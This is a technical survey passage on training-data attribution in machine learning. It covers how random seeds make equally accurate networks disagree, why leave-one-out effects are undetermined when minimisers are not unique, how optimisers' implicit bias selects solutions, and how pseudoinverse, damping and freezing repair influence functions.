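Apicella and colleagues studied which kinds of randomness make networks disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of their training batches, or only in their dropout masks (which units were randomly switched off during training). All three varied in a fourth pool.

On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation between runs of at most half a percentage point. Ambiguity, the share of test images on which at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels, nevertheless reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about 93%, ambiguity was typically below 20%. These figures do not measure how often two particular runs would differ, because an image counts as ambiguous even if 99 networks agree and one does not.

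The source of randomness mattered much more for small networks trained on tables of numerical features than for networks trained on images. On tables, when only the initial weights varied, accuracy was more spread out, so fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks disagreed more. Varying only the batch order or dropout usually gave more near-best networks and less disagreement among them. The number of good models is therefore a poor predictor of how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the architecture explained the difference between tables and images, since they used different architectures for the two.

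Language models pretrained with different seeds also reach similar accuracy but give different answers. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had sudden loss spikes.

To compare individual answers to multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

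$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the first seed settled at about $\kappa = 0.5$ after 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, $\kappa = 0.5$ means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Agreement was higher near step 1,000, at about $\kappa = 0.7$. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong default answer.

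These runs do not separate the effects of initialisation and data order, because each seed changed both. The seeds also changed how documents were packed into training sequences, so a sequence in one run generally has no exact counterpart in another. Any comparison of influence across the runs would therefore have to be by document.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 16.0% of the test images. On the less familiar images in ObjectNet,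 which shows objects in more varied settings and positions, pairs disagreed on an average of 50.9%.

Much of this increase in disagreement is due to the difficulty of the images. The error rate also rose, from 24% to 74%, and the ratio of disagreement to error hardly changed, from 0.66 to 0.69. Distorted images provide better evidence that seeds change a network's general behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the ImageNet test set, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 2.4 percentage points, over 20 times its value on the original images.

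Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model still disagree. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image classifier 30 times from one checkpoint, and pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet and 25.3% of ObjectNet. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces disagreement, but two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still give different labels to a query near the decision boundary, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

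### Stable averages and unstable predictions

Differences between runs largely cancel out in an average over many queries. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the 10,000 test images. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. A good score on the test set was mostly luck, since the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

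The reason is that errors on different images are almost independent of each other. Let $p_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$. If the errors are independent across runs, the variance of the error rate on $m$ images is

$$\frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i (1 - p_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

The same formula implies considerable disagreement on individual images. A standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images means that the sum of the terms $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about 210. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets image $i$ right is $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the runs differ on about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. Each run gets about 558 images wrong, and the other run gets about 210 of those right. These differences roughly cancel, so the two runs have about the same accuracy.

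Attribution concerns one query at a time, so this cancellation does not help it. Jordan found one test image that 36.2% of the runs classified correctly and another that 60.7% did. If a network misclassifies the first image, retraining it on the same data with a new seed would correct the error about 36% of the time. The average can be stable whatever the value of $p_i$ for the query that someone wants to explain.

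Even the averages are less stable in some other settings. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, again for an unlimited supply of similar queries. For ImageNet classifiers, the estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. By contrast, a regularised linear model trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points on the test set, as expected when the loss has a single minimiser.

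Jordan also confirmed a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial parameters can produce as much disagreement as changing the whole seed, although the effect depends on how long the networks are trained. If training is this sensitive, holding most sources of randomness fixed may do little to reduce disagreement.

### Rashomon sets compared with solution sets

These experiments sample Rashomon sets, which coincide with the solution sets of the previous section if $E$ is the training loss, the reference is a loss minimiser and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero. A positive $\varepsilon$ also admits models that do not minimise the loss. This suits deep learning, where a run may end without reaching a minimiser, but it makes the size of the set depend on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

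When $E$ is the error on held-out data, neither the solution set nor the Rashomon set necessarily contains the other. A network that fits every training example exactly but generalises badly is in the solution set but not the Rashomon set. A network can also generalise well enough to be in the Rashomon set without reaching the lowest possible training loss. High disagreement in a held-out Rashomon set is therefore only indirect evidence about how much exact minimisers disagree.

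Both sets also include parameter settings that no ordinary training run would reach. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) notes that any estimate from a finite sample of models understates the multiplicity of the full Rashomon set. This is not always a defect for attribution, because the leave-one-out effect compares only models that the chosen training procedure returns. The other settings become relevant if the optimiser or the distribution of initial weights changes, because training may then reach a different part of the set.

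### Do equally good networks have the same influential examples?

If two networks trained on the same data from different seeds label a query "cat" and "dog", the data alone do not explain either answer. Such disagreement puts a precise limit on how stable some attribution methods can be across seeds. Representer point selection, for instance, splits a trained network's output on a query into a sum of contributions, one per training example. If two networks' outputs differ by $\Delta$, the absolute differences between their contributions, summed over the training examples, must be at least $\Delta$, however well the method works.

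No such limit applies to the leave-one-out effect, which is a difference between outputs. Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on a query from 0.2 to 0.3 under one seed and from 0.7 to 0.8 under another. The networks disagree about the query, but the effect is 0.1 in both cases. Conversely, networks that agree on a query may depend on different training examples. Apicella and colleagues found something similar for input features. Networks that gave an input the same label often differed in which features mattered most, especially when their initial weights had varied.

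Few studies have made this comparison for training examples. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on multiplicity, 35% of which deal with conflicting predictions. The work it describes on conflicting explanations concerns the importance of input features and the changes to an input that would alter a decision.

The most direct evidence comes from Karthikeyan and Søgaard's *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021). They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST, about 1,000 training examples) and the letter A from B (CoMNIST, about 800). The networks were between 95% and 100% accurate. For each of 200 test images, they scored the influence of every training example under four initialisations, with the data order fixed, and compared the scores between pairs of runs. They computed leave-one-out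 effects by retraining from the same initial weights with and without the example.

| Method | Correlation, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST | Overlap of top tenth, MNIST | Overlap of top tenth, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.01 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.00 | 26% | 27% |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 56% | 63% |
| Representer points | 0.86 | 0.63 | 62% | 64% |
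| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.96 | 55% | 35% |

TracIn adds up the similarity between the gradients of the training example and the query at several points during training, while gradient cosine compares their directions once, at the end. Two lists of the top tenth would overlap by 10% by chance alone, so the examples with the largest leave-one-out effects under one initialisation were hardly more likely than others to have large effects under another.

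This small study used easy tasks, where removing one example among a thousand probably changes very little, so noise from training can easily hide any stable effect. It still shows that a leave-one-out score from one seed can be almost useless for predicting the score from another. The gradient-based scores in the last three rows were much more stable, but not necessarily accurate. Karthikeyan and Søgaard report that their most stable methods, representer points and the simple gradient comparisons, were also the worst at detecting training examples planted to corrupt the model.

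Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found in *f-INE* that data order alone can change influence scores. They trained a small network on part of MNIST in two orders that differed only by swapping two images of the same class. One of these images scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and a related method called TRAK also selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across several shuffles. *Responsibility* (2022) reports a more mixed result for a digit classifier trained with three seeds. The runs shared some of their most influential training images, but each also had its own.

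Two newer papers report greater stability. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces interpretable components of language models back to training data, found highly consistent rankings across seeds. That test measured sensitivity to incidental randomness in the attribution pipeline, which is a weaker test of stability than training separate models. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular-data models trained on many synthetic tasks and compared rankings of those tasks across seeds and checkpoints. Its stability score was 0.85 for influence estimates, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised these scores to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84, partly because tasks within a group can substitute for one another.

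Both papers measured how stable the estimates were, but neither retrained networks to obtain the leave-one-out effects. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment, several kinds of estimate correlated strongly between initialisations, but the effects found by retraining did not. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the leave-one-out effect has a stable value.

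## Why deleting an example leaves the retrained model undetermined

A model that interpolates its training data also interpolates any subset of that data. Its parameters therefore still minimise the loss after an example is deleted, so retraining could return the same model. It could also return many others, and the training loss does not determine which.

### The solution set after a deletion

Write $M(D)$ for the solution set of a dataset $D$. Suppose that no example's loss can be negative and that the trained parameters $\theta^*$ interpolate, so $\ell(z_i, \theta^*) = 0$ for every $i$. After the deletion of $z$, the remaining losses are still zero:

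$$L(\theta^*; D \setminus z) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{z_i \ne z} \ell(z_i, \theta^*) = 0.$$

No parameters can do better, so $\theta^*$ belongs to $M(D \setminus z)$. The same holds for every other member of $M(D)$, because once one setting reaches zero loss, all minimisers must. Hence

$$M(D) \subseteq M(D \setminus z).$$

Deleting an example removes a constraint, so the solution set stays the same or grows. In Cooper's count, deleting one example with a single numerical target raises the set's dimension from $p - n$ to $p - n + 1$.

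*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) makes the same observation about unlearning, the attempt to turn a trained model into one trained without certain examples. Earlier theory defined the target of unlearning as the minimiser of the loss on the retained data. This definition fails for an interpolating model because the original model already minimises that loss, even though it may carry information about the deleted examples.

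Without interpolation, the first step of the proof fails. The examples' gradients sum to zero at a minimiser, but each gradient need not be zero. If the gradient of $z$ is nonzero at $\theta^*$, then $\theta^*$ is no longer a minimiser once $z$ is deleted. In the first section's example, deleting the 6 moved the minimiser from 3 to 2, so the old and new solution sets are disjoint.

Deleting an example can even shrink the set of minimisers. Under the loss $|\theta - z_i|$ with data 0 and 2, every $\theta$ from 0 to 2 minimises the total loss, but if we delete the 2, only $\theta = 0$ does.

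Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, and with cross-entropy they cannot. A weaker version of the result still holds for them. Since the deleted loss is not negative,

$$L(\theta^*; D \setminus z) \le \frac{n}{n-1}\, L(\theta^*; D).$$

If a classifier has an average loss of 0.001 on 50,000 examples and the loss is never negative, its average loss on any 49,999 of them is at most 0.00100002, which is also the most it can be above the minimum. This bound is too loose to be useful for a pretrained language model, because its training loss is far above zero.

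### A model with two weights

Take the linear model $F(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with squared loss and two training examples. Example $a$ has input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, and example $b$ has input $(1, 1)$ and target 2. The measurement is $w_2$, the model's prediction at the query input $(0, 1)$.

Fitting $a$ requires $w_1 = 1$ and fitting $b$ requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so the only solution is $(1, 1)$, which predicts 1 for the query. The classical assumptions all hold on these data. The Hessian of the training loss has eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38, so the loss is strongly convex, and every run that converges ends at $(1, 1)$.

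Deleting $b$ leaves the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2$, which does not depend on $w_2$. Its minimisers are the points $(1, s)$ for every real $s$, so the leave-one-out effect of $b$, which is $s - 1$, can be any real number.

The gradient of this loss is $(2(w_1 - 1),\, 0)$, so gradient descent moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Warm-start retraining continues from the trained parameters, $(1, 1)$, where the gradient is zero, so the weights don't move and the effect is 0. Cold-start retraining trains again from an initialisation. If it starts from $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(1, 0)$, for an effect of −1. If it starts from $(0, 3)$, it ends at $(1, 3)$, for an effect of +2.

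Deleting $a$ instead leaves the single condition $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts until they satisfy it.

| Starting weights | Effect of deleting $a$ | Effect of deleting $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), warm start | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | +1.5 | +2 |

Training on the full data leads to the same model from all four starts. But from $(0, 0)$ only deleting $b$ changes the prediction, while from $(0, 1)$ only deleting $a$ does.

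The full data has a unique minimiser, but the leave-one-out effect also depends on the reduced data, which does not. The influence function considers what happens as $b$ is gradually downweighted. While $b$ has any positive weight, $(1, 1)$ is the only minimiser, but when the weight reaches zero, every point on a line minimises the loss. The derivative at full weight is correctly zero, but it does not determine which point on the line retraining will return.

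### The range of possible effects

The range of effects collects every value that the training loss allows. For a trained model $\theta^*$ it is

$$R(z, q) = \big\{ f(q, \theta') - f(q, \theta^*) \;:\; \theta' \in M(D \setminus z) \big\}.$$

If $\theta^*$ interpolates, it is itself one of the possible $\theta'$, so the range of possible leave-one-out effects always contains zero. If the range has only one value, that value must be zero, so the training loss alone can never determine a non-zero effect. Any non-zero effect measured by retraining such a model therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

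For a linear model's predictions, the range is either zero alone or the entire real line. Block and colleagues show that, given one solution, all the others come from adding to its weights a vector $v$ orthogonal to the remaining inputs. This changes the prediction for a query $q$ by $v \cdot q$. If $q$ is a linear combination of the remaining inputs, the change is always zero. Otherwise some $v$ changes the prediction, and scaling that $v$ can change it by any amount. In the two-weight example, deleting $b$ cannot affect the prediction for $(3, 0)$, which is a multiple of $a$'s input, but it allows the prediction for $(0, 1)$ to take any value.

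As with a Rashomon set, training a deep network with many seeds samples only part of this range.

### Four ways to choose a solution

Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) study the same ambiguity in a more general setting in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. In a bilevel problem, the objective of an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one. They list influence estimation as an example. In the leave-one-out case, the inner problem is training, and the outer objective is the measurement on the query. The outer variable $u$ can be the list of weights on the training examples, with a weight of zero for the deleted example.

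Most methods for such problems assume that the inner problem has one solution for each $u$. Vicol and colleagues instead write a set-valued response,

$$S(u) = \arg\min_{w} f(u, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the inner parameters and $f$ for the inner loss. Something must then choose a member of $S(u)$.

In the classical literature, the optimistic choice is the member with the lowest outer objective, and the pessimistic choice is the member with the highest. If the measurement is the loss on the query, these choices give the two ends of the range of effects. Suppose the correct answer for the query in the two-weight example is 3. The full model predicts 1, for a squared error of 4. After $b$ is deleted, the optimistic choice is $w_2 = 3$, which has no error, so the effect is −4. There is no pessimistic choice, because the error grows without limit as $w_2$ moves away from 3. Vicol and colleagues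 question whether either choice is useful, and most common algorithms are not designed to find them.

The other two choices describe what such algorithms do. A cold start runs the inner optimiser to convergence from a fixed initialisation $w_0$, whereas a warm start runs it from the previous inner solution. When the inner loss is quadratic, both return the point of $S(u)$ nearest to where they began:

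$$w^*(u) = \arg\min_{w \in S(u)} \lVert w - w_{\text{start}} \rVert^2.$$

If the inner loss is strongly convex, $S(u)$ has one member and the two choices agree.

For an interpolating model, a warm start projects $\theta^*$ onto a set that already contains it. The leave-one-out effect is then definite but useless, because it is zero for every example and every query, even for $b$, whose removal leaves the second weight undetermined by the data. Vicol and colleagues likewise found that warm-started models can retain a surprising amount of information from earlier stages of training.

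### Gradient descent in linear regression

An optimiser with a given starting point picks one member of the solution set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the selection of one interpolating solution by the optimisation path "implicit regularisation", which is also commonly known as "implicit bias".

The rule is simplest in linear regression with more weights than examples. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain why gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting point $w_0$. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move away from $w_0$ in directions that those inputs span. Exactly one solution can be reached this way, the foot of the perpendicular from $w_0$ to the solution set. If training converges to a solution, it reaches this point whatever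 the step size or batch size. The same is true with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, if training starts from zero.

This gives the leave-one-out effect a formula. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the remaining inputs. Retraining from $w_0$ ends at $w_0 + P(\theta^* - w_0)$, so for the prediction on a query $q$,

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) = -\,q^{\top} (I - P)(\theta^* - w_0).$$

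Block and colleagues prove the case $w_0 = 0$, in which the retrained weights are the projection of the old ones. The matrix $I - P$ keeps the directions orthogonal to the remaining inputs, and in those directions the retrained weights have their initial values. For $b$, the formula gives the second starting weight minus 1, which is 0, −1 or +2 for the starts in the example above.

Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, avoid the ambiguity by defining leave-one-out error through a learning algorithm that maps each dataset to one function. They study kernel regression, which replaces the dot products of linear regression with a more general similarity between inputs. With a matrix $K$ of similarities between the training inputs and a regularisation strength $\lambda$, the error on example $i$ after training without it is

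$$\Delta_i = \frac{y_i - F(x_i)}{1 - A_{ii}}, \qquad A = K(K + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $F$ is the model trained on all the data. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model interpolates, and the numerator and denominator both vanish. Their ratio does not. If $K$ is invertible, it tends to $(K^{-1}y)_i / (K^{-1})_{ii}$.

In the two-weight example, this limit is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Trained from zero without $b$, the model predicts 1 at $b$'s input, where the target is 2. Once a selection rule is fixed, a model with zero training error can therefore have a definite, non-zero leave-one-out error. Bachmann and colleagues apply the formula to kernels that approximate very wide networks to predict generalisation.

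Other optimisers select a minimiser by more complicated rules. Gunasekar and colleagues fit two weights to one example, with input $(1, 2)$ and target 1, by natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient with a matrix that depends on the current weights. Different step sizes led to different minimisers. With such an optimiser, an example's influence depends partly on the step size.

### Margins in classification

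Cross-entropy has no minimiser on data that a linear classifier can separate, but training still settles on a direction for the weights, and the direction alone determines the predicted labels. Let each label be +1 or −1, and multiply each input by its label, so that a classifier is correct on example $i$ when $w \cdot x_i > 0$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges, from any starting point, to the direction of

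$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. As the weights grow, each example's loss decays exponentially with its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. These examples, called support vectors, satisfy $\hat{w} \cdot x_i = 1$. The solution is a weighted sum of them, $\hat{w} = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i = 0$ for every other example.

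Deleting an example that is not a support vector therefore changes nothing in the limit. The same weighted sum still satisfies the optimality conditions of the smaller problem, which is convex and has a unique solution, so $\hat{w}$ is that solution. For example, with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$ and only the first input is a support vector. Deleting $(2, 1)$ leaves the direction unchanged, but deleting $(1, 0)$ turns it by 27 degrees.

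Under this rule, very few examples can affect the classifier. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) restates a classical result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which implies that at most $d + 1$ examples determine the maximum-margin classifier in $d$ dimensions. Deleting any one of the other examples leaves the classifier unchanged, even in a dataset of millions.

Actual training runs approach this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the weights are $\hat{w} \log t$ plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Between a million and a billion steps, $\log t$ grows only from 13.8 to 20.7, so the relative size of a constant remainder falls by a third. Until the remainder is negligible, the starting point and the other examples still matter. Influence also has to be measured on the predicted label, or on the score divided by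 the norm of the weights, because the loss on a query tends to zero if the classifier gets it right and to infinity if it gets it wrong.

The maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser that most large networks use, rescales the step for each weight separately. When every step uses the full dataset, Adam favours the classifier with the largest margin relative to its largest absolute weight, rather than its Euclidean norm. On the single example $(1, 2)$, gradient descent approaches the direction $(1, 2)$ and this form of Adam approaches $(1, 1)$, so the two classifiers give opposite labels to the query $(-3, 2)$.

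Batch size also affects which solution Adam selects. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on certain datasets Adam converges to the solution with the maximum Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time. On general data, their analysis of a simplified version of Adam suggests that the margin is measured in a norm that depends on the dataset. Deleting an example can then change both the rule for selecting a solution and the set of solutions available.

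### How far the rules extend to deep networks

For nonlinear networks the known results are weaker. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied a single unit, $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, trained from zero with infinitely small steps. They proved that the zero-loss solution gradient descent reaches cannot be described as the one that minimises some function of the weights, unless that function is constant away from the origin and so does not distinguish between solutions. The norm is still an approximate guide, because the solution reached has at most twice the smallest possible norm.

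One of their constructions starts with two examples, with inputs $(3, -1, 0)$ and $(4, 2, 0)$ and targets 16 and 18. The smallest weights that fit them are $(5, -1, 0)$. These weights also fit a third example, with input $(0, 5, 5)$ and target 0, because the weighted sum is −5 and the ReLU returns zero. A minimum-norm rule would therefore give the third example no influence. But gradient descent ends with a third weight between −0.22 and −0.20 when this example is in the data, and 0 when it is not. For the query $(0, 0, -1)$, deleting the example lowers the prediction from about 0.21 to 0.

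The difference arises early in training. At first the second weight rises above zero, so the unit responds to the third input, and gradient descent pushes the third weight down to correct the error. Later the second weight turns negative and the unit stops responding, but the change to the third weight remains. An example can influence the final model by changing the path of training, even if it places no binding constraint on the end point.

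Gradient descent comes closer to the minimum-norm solution in some special cases. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a proof by Boursier and colleagues that gradient descent reaches this solution when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. The paper itself measures the distance between the gradient descent and minimum-norm solutions for networks of one or two units on data of sufficiently high dimension.

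For classification, the margin theory extends to deep networks, but less precisely. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the parameters, such as fully connected ReLU networks without biases. They prove that if such a network comes to classify all its training examples correctly, any direction to which training converges satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the maximum-margin problem, which are first-order conditions for an optimum.

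For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions of the margin problem identify a single solution, and deleting an example with zero weight in these conditions does not change it. A deep network's margin problem is not convex, so several directions may satisfy the conditions, and some of these may not have the largest margin. Deleting a zero-weight example still leaves the old direction a valid KKT point, but a new training run may reach a different one.

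*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the theory to newer optimisers. Adam again favours the margin relative to the largest absolute weight, while Muon, which replaces each weight matrix's update with a nearby orthogonal one, favours a margin relative to the matrices' spectral norms. These results again concern only KKT points, and they assume that the learning rate decays and that the weights converge in direction. They also require the network to classify the training set perfectly, which language model pretraining does not achieve. No theorem yet identifies which solution training selects for the networks that people most want to explain.

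### Does the procedure settle the question?

A natural reply is that the non-uniqueness of minimisers doesn't matter, because the counterfactual is about a training procedure. Engineers get a model by running a program, not by drawing one from the set of minimisers, and with a fixed seed that program would have returned one particular model had the example been absent.

The reply is right that this makes the effect definite, and it fits the framework of Li and colleagues, in which the training process is part of the definition of influence. Their experiments show that the process matters even when the minimiser is unique. In their regularised logistic regression, ranking examples by the effect of a single gradient step gave nearly uncorrelated results with ranking them by the minimiser's response to a tiny reweighting, although both started from the same optimum. When there are several minimisers,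 the process must be described in more detail. Li and colleagues list the process behind leave-one-out simply as "retraining", but runs from $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ both fit that description, and they give $b$ effects of opposite sign.

The reply makes influence depend on where training started, as well as on the data and the trained model. Suppose one team trains the two-weight model from $(0, 0)$ and another from $(0, 1)$. They use the same dataset and obtain the same weights, but the first team correctly reports that only $b$ matters for the query, and the second correctly reports that only $a$ does. An attribution method that takes only the final parameters and the data as input, as influence functions do, must give both teams the same scores, so it is wrong for at least one of them, however accurately it computes its formula.

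Block and colleagues take a different course and choose the selection rule on principle. They define the retrained model as the minimiser of the loss on the retained data that also minimises some measure of complexity $R$:

$$\theta^*_{-z} \in \arg\min_{\theta} R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in M(D \setminus z).$$

With the Euclidean norm as $R$, deleting $b$ has the effect −1 whatever the seed. This rule sets anything the data do not determine to zero by default, which is easier to defend than a random starting value. It works only if the minimiser of $R$ is unique, or at least if all the minimisers compute the same function, and Kim and colleagues' counterexamples show that choosing the smallest weights does not always guarantee this. The rule also describes an ideal procedure, not actual training. Even Vardi and Shamir's single unit, trained from zero, departs from the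 minimum-norm solution, so for a deep network one would have to retrain to find out how far the result is from that solution.

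## What the influence formula returns when the minimiser is not unique

An influence function differentiates the trained parameters with respect to one example's weight and extrapolates, without retraining. This does not remove the question of which minimiser a new run would reach. If the Hessian has flat directions, the formula has no definite value until someone decides how the parameters may move along them. If the model interpolates its training data, the formula gives zero for every example, even one whose removal would greatly change the retrained model.

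### Many responses to one deletion

The influence function rests on a system of linear equations for the velocity $v = \theta'(0)$ at which the parameters begin to move as the example $z$ loses weight:

$$H v = \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The influence formula requires solving a linear system in the Hessian $H$, which has one solution when $H$ is invertible. If there is a flat direction $k$, so that $Hk = 0$, then adding any nonzero multiple of $k$ to a solution gives another solution. Vicol and colleagues note the same ambiguity in every bilevel problem with an overparameterised inner model.

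We now train the earlier linear model with two weights on two examples that share the input $(1, 1)$ but have targets 1 and 3. The objective is half the sum of the squared errors. Using a sum instead of an average removes the factor $1/n$ from the influence formula. The objective depends only on $w_1 + w_2$ and is lowest when $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. All four entries of the Hessian are 2, so the curvature is 4 along $(1, 1)$ and zero along $(1, -1)$.

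The example with target 3 has the gradient $(-1, -1)$, and the equations for deleting it require only that $v_1 + v_2 = -\tfrac12$. The responses $(-\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, $(0, -\tfrac12)$ and $(5, -5.5)$ all satisfy this. They give influences of −0.25, −0.5 and −5.5 for the query $(0, 1)$, but all give −0.5 for the query $(1, 1)$.

Adding $k$ to the response changes the estimate by $\nabla f(q, \theta^*) \cdot k$, so the choice of response does not affect the estimate for a query whose gradient is orthogonal to every flat direction. Flat directions that come from symmetries change no output, so every query's gradient is orthogonal to them, and the millions of them in a language model do not make any document's influence ambiguous. The ambiguity comes from flat directions that preserve the outputs on the training data but change the output on the query.

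Even when the formula has a single value, the leave-one-out effect may not, as in the earlier example with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

The equations may also have no solution. Suppose that two examples have the losses $\theta^4 + \theta$ and $\theta^4 - \theta$. Their sum has its minimum at $\theta = 0$, where the Hessian is 0 but the first example's gradient is 1, so no $v$ satisfies $0 \cdot v = 1$. Reducing the first example's weight by a small amount $t$ moves the minimiser to about $(t/8)^{1/3}$, which changes at an infinite rate at $t = 0$.

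### Pseudoinverse, damping and freezing

Researchers use three main repairs, and each amounts to choosing one response.

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian and leaves the others at zero. When the equations have solutions, it gives the one with the smallest norm, which Vicol and colleagues adopt as the canonical response. In the example, this solution is $(-\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, which gives an influence of −0.25 on the query $(0, 1)$.

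Which response is smallest depends on the units. If we record the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, the training input becomes $(1, 10)$ and the query $(0, 10)$. The possible predictions are the same as before, but the smallest response now gives an influence of −0.495. In linear regression there is still a good reason to choose the smallest response, because gradient descent also never moves the weights along a flat direction, and its solution depends on the units in the same way. Retraining by gradient descent from any fixed starting point changes the prediction by −0.5 with centimetres and by −0.99 with millimetres. The pseudoinverse gives half of the correct change in both cases, and this error comes from extrapolation rather than from the choice of response.

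Damping replaces $H$ with $H + \delta I$ for a small $\delta > 0$. Vicol and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\delta}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$ to the objective, which keeps the counterfactual model near the trained one. With $\delta = 1$, the influence in the example changes from −0.25 to −0.2.

Freezing holds the parameters fixed along the flat directions and solves the equations along the remaining ones. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) recommends a version that uses Arnoldi iteration to find the directions of largest curvature, positive or negative, and freezes all the others. Freezing only the exactly flat directions would give the same result as the pseudoinverse. In practice, computed eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, so the user has to decide how close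 to zero an eigenvalue must be for its direction to count as flat.

The repairs differ in how they treat weak curvature. The table gives the factor by which each multiplies the gradient's component along a direction.

| Curvature | Pseudoinverse | Damping, $\delta = 0.01$ | Freezing all but the steepest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

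In the last row, damping applies its largest factor to a direction in which the Hessian provides no information. For the losses $\theta^4 \pm \theta$, deleting the first example moves the minimiser by 0.63, while damping predicts 100 and the pseudoinverse predicts 0.

Most recent implementations avoid this case by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which comes from treating the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near $\theta^*$. For squared loss, the flat directions of $G$ are those that leave every training output unchanged to first order. No training example's gradient has a component along these directions, so the damped response doesn't either. $G$ also has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes when it adopts $G$.

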